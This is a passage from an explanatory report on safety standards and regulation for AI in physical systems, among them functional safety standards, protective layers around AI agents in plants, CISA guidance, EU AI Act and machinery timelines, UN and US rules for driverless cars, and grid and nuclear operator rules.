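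Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements", and the scope described by BSI, Britain's standards body, is the same as the predecessor's. Progress is slow. The Part 1 project dates from May 2024, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which collects examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

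UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020. Assessors use it to evaluate the safety case itself. The standard lists subjects that the case must address and requires measurements after release that could show a claim to be false, similar to the count of trips on the tanks. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Koopman, whose criticism of Waymo's fixes appears above, was its principal author.

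The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets requirements for industrial robots' protective functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force near people. The software that chooses the robot's next movement can stay outside those functions, as long as it can't override them. Humanoids complicate this because they balance on two legs and may fall on somebody if an emergency stop cuts their power. ISO has begun a separate standard for robots that must balance actively.

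### Certify the protection, not the agent

Learned components are hard to certify, so plants usually certify a conventional protective layer and leave the agent uncertified. The safety case then assumes that the agent may at some point send the worst command its action space allows. ISO/IEC and BSI describe this arrangement, and Yokkaichi follows the same principle by keeping its alarms and interlocks outside the AI.

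The approach works if the layer can detect the danger with its own simple sensors and bring the equipment to a safe state in time. A float switch can do both. The company can then update the agent without recertifying the switch, and the tank's safety case assumes only that the agent will trip the switch no more than once a year. IEC forbids engineers to assume that an uncertified controller fails dangerously less than once in about 11 years, so assuming one trip a year is well within the limit. The approach fails if the layer has to intervene every week or can't measure the danger, such as the wrong liquid in the tank.

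A protective layer works badly for driving. To keep a car from hitting a child, the layer has to detect the child, and recognising people in traffic requires learned software. Perception therefore becomes part of the safety function.

A simpler layer such as automatic braking can still help, because it doesn't have to distinguish a pedestrian from a sofa. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. But automatic braking can't respond to every radar echo, since an emergency stop for an overhead sign at 65 mph is also dangerous. Nor can it recognize a closed lane or a school bus that is loading. Adding a second perception system with different sensors catches more errors, but both systems may miss a person in dark clothing on an unlit road. Developers of driverless cars therefore still have to show that the learned component itself is safe enough.

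### Official advice for plants

Plant operators can also use the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. It advises limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anybody notices and AI may respond too slowly. NSA, one of the agencies, summarises a more basic condition: use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). Using AI to control a tank that a PID controller can keep at 9.2 m probably doesn't meet that condition.

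Operators should also set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. On the tank, the conventional controller could take over if the level stays more than 0.2 m from its target for ten minutes, or after a second trip in a year. CISA leaves the figures to the operator, which is sensible because a threshold that suits a water tank would be far too slow for a reactor.

The guidance also warns that adding AI "inevitably generates new failure states", which operators should include in their safety and emergency procedures. An existing procedure for the tank might cover a stuck valve and a power cut. With the agent added, it must also cover an update that loads the wrong version, a frozen agent whose last command stays in force, and the agent and a standby controller both setting the inflow at once. The procedure must explain how to bypass or replace the agent, which requires a working standby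 controller. After two years of disuse, that controller's settings may no longer suit the tank.

CISA recommends testing first on separate equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and finally in the plant. Logs should identify the agent separately from human users, so that investigators can tell whether the agent or a person took an action such as opening a valve. CISA and its partner agencies admit that AI standards mostly address office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. The guidance is voluntary, so each plant decides whether to follow it.

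### Assessment before use in Europe

European law requires an assessment before a product goes on the market, although often the manufacturer may carry it out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and took machinery out of its main regime. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. As of December 2026, the main dates for physical systems are still ahead:

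| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as lifts, originally due on 2 August 2027, and matching rules for machinery |

The date for the Machinery Regulation comes from the Northern Ireland Assembly, which examined the change because part of it applies there. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms the dates for critical infrastructure and lifts.

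The tank agent in a public water supply would count as high-risk only if it were a "safety component". Under the new definition, that means its purpose is to prevent harm or its failure would endanger health, safety or property. AI that only optimises performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger somebody. The agent would qualify if it ran an unprotected tank above a footpath. If the tank had a float switch and an overflow pipe, the agent's failure might only waste water, and the definition doesn't specify whether such protection counts. If it does, companies would have a legal incentive to put a certified layer around the agent.

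A high-risk classification wouldn't normally involve an outside assessor. Among the stand-alone uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems currently involve one. Types of system already on the market when the rules take effect may also stay there without complying until their design changes significantly. If an agent already on the market is updated every month, whether it must comply depends on which changes count as significant.

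Machinery rules are stricter in one respect, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network that no longer changes after training. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must also write requirements for high-risk AI in machinery that match those of the AI Act. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards. EUROGIP cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

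### UN rules for driverless cars

Many countries are about to require a safety case for driverless cars by law. A UN vehicle forum approved common rules in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads, monitor them after release, and equip them to record safety data.

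Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts under separate treaties. One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The text for type approval isn't law yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

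The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but finds no measurable performance limits. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than Waymo's published benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody can prove statistically before release that a car meets it, because that would take too many miles of driving, so approval will rest largely on the argument that the car is safe enough.

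Minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters deliberately relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. It is easier for a company to tune its software to pass a fixed test than to satisfy an open-ended review. But reviewers in different countries may accept different arguments, and the treaty is designed for countries to recognise each other's approvals. A lenient authority could therefore let a system with a weak safety case into many markets.

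National rules will still differ. The EU has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026. China is preparing a more detailed rule based on the UN draft. Britain still had to write the detailed regulations under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 when the UN rules passed, according to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*.

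### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and puts it on the road without federal approval. Those standards cover equipment and include no test of how well a car drives itself. Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA investigates incidents and seeks recalls. States can also require their own permits, as California does.

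Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government is working on rules for driving behaviour. The regulatory agenda of the Office of Management and Budget lists a plan to ask for public comment on how to assess driverless cars, with the eventual aim of objective and repeatable tests. NHTSA is also removing obstacles, and in June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would give NHTSA more authority over driverless cars and replace separate state rules with a federal framework.

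The US can't easily adopt the UN approach, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. Sidley expects that the US almost certainly won't turn the UN text into national regulations, though the text may influence what regulators regard as good evidence. Outsiders can check the result of a repeatable test, but a car may pass in the test's ten construction zones and fail in another.

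Recalls draw on real-world evidence, which a regulator deciding before release mostly lacks. But the public bears the risk while that evidence accumulates, and the regulator needs enough staff to notice problems. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's workforce fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. Congress ordered 22 new safety rules between 2012 and 2015, and the agency had finished six by 2022. Given that record, a federal driving test may be years away.

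### Grids and nuclear plants

Grid and nuclear regulators mostly control who may operate equipment and how that equipment must behave, whatever software it runs. In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require grid control rooms to staff their real-time desks with certified human operators. Automation is still allowed, and conventional software has adjusted power plant output every few seconds for decades, but an AI agent can't replace a certified operator.

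Another NERC standard, which the federal energy regulator approved in 2025, addresses failures like the one during the Blue Cut fire. It requires solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected during disturbances that fall within set limits. The requirement applies to a grid battery whether an agent or a fixed rule controls it.

Long-standing US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so the details may change. The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published non-binding joint principles for AI in 2024.

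Reactors also have conventional automatic controls, so the licensing rule doesn't exclude software. But before replacing those controls with a learned controller, the company that runs the plant has to evaluate the change, and it needs the NRC's approval if the change would increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. Without a reliable estimate of how often the learned controller fails, the company would struggle to show that the increase is minimal.
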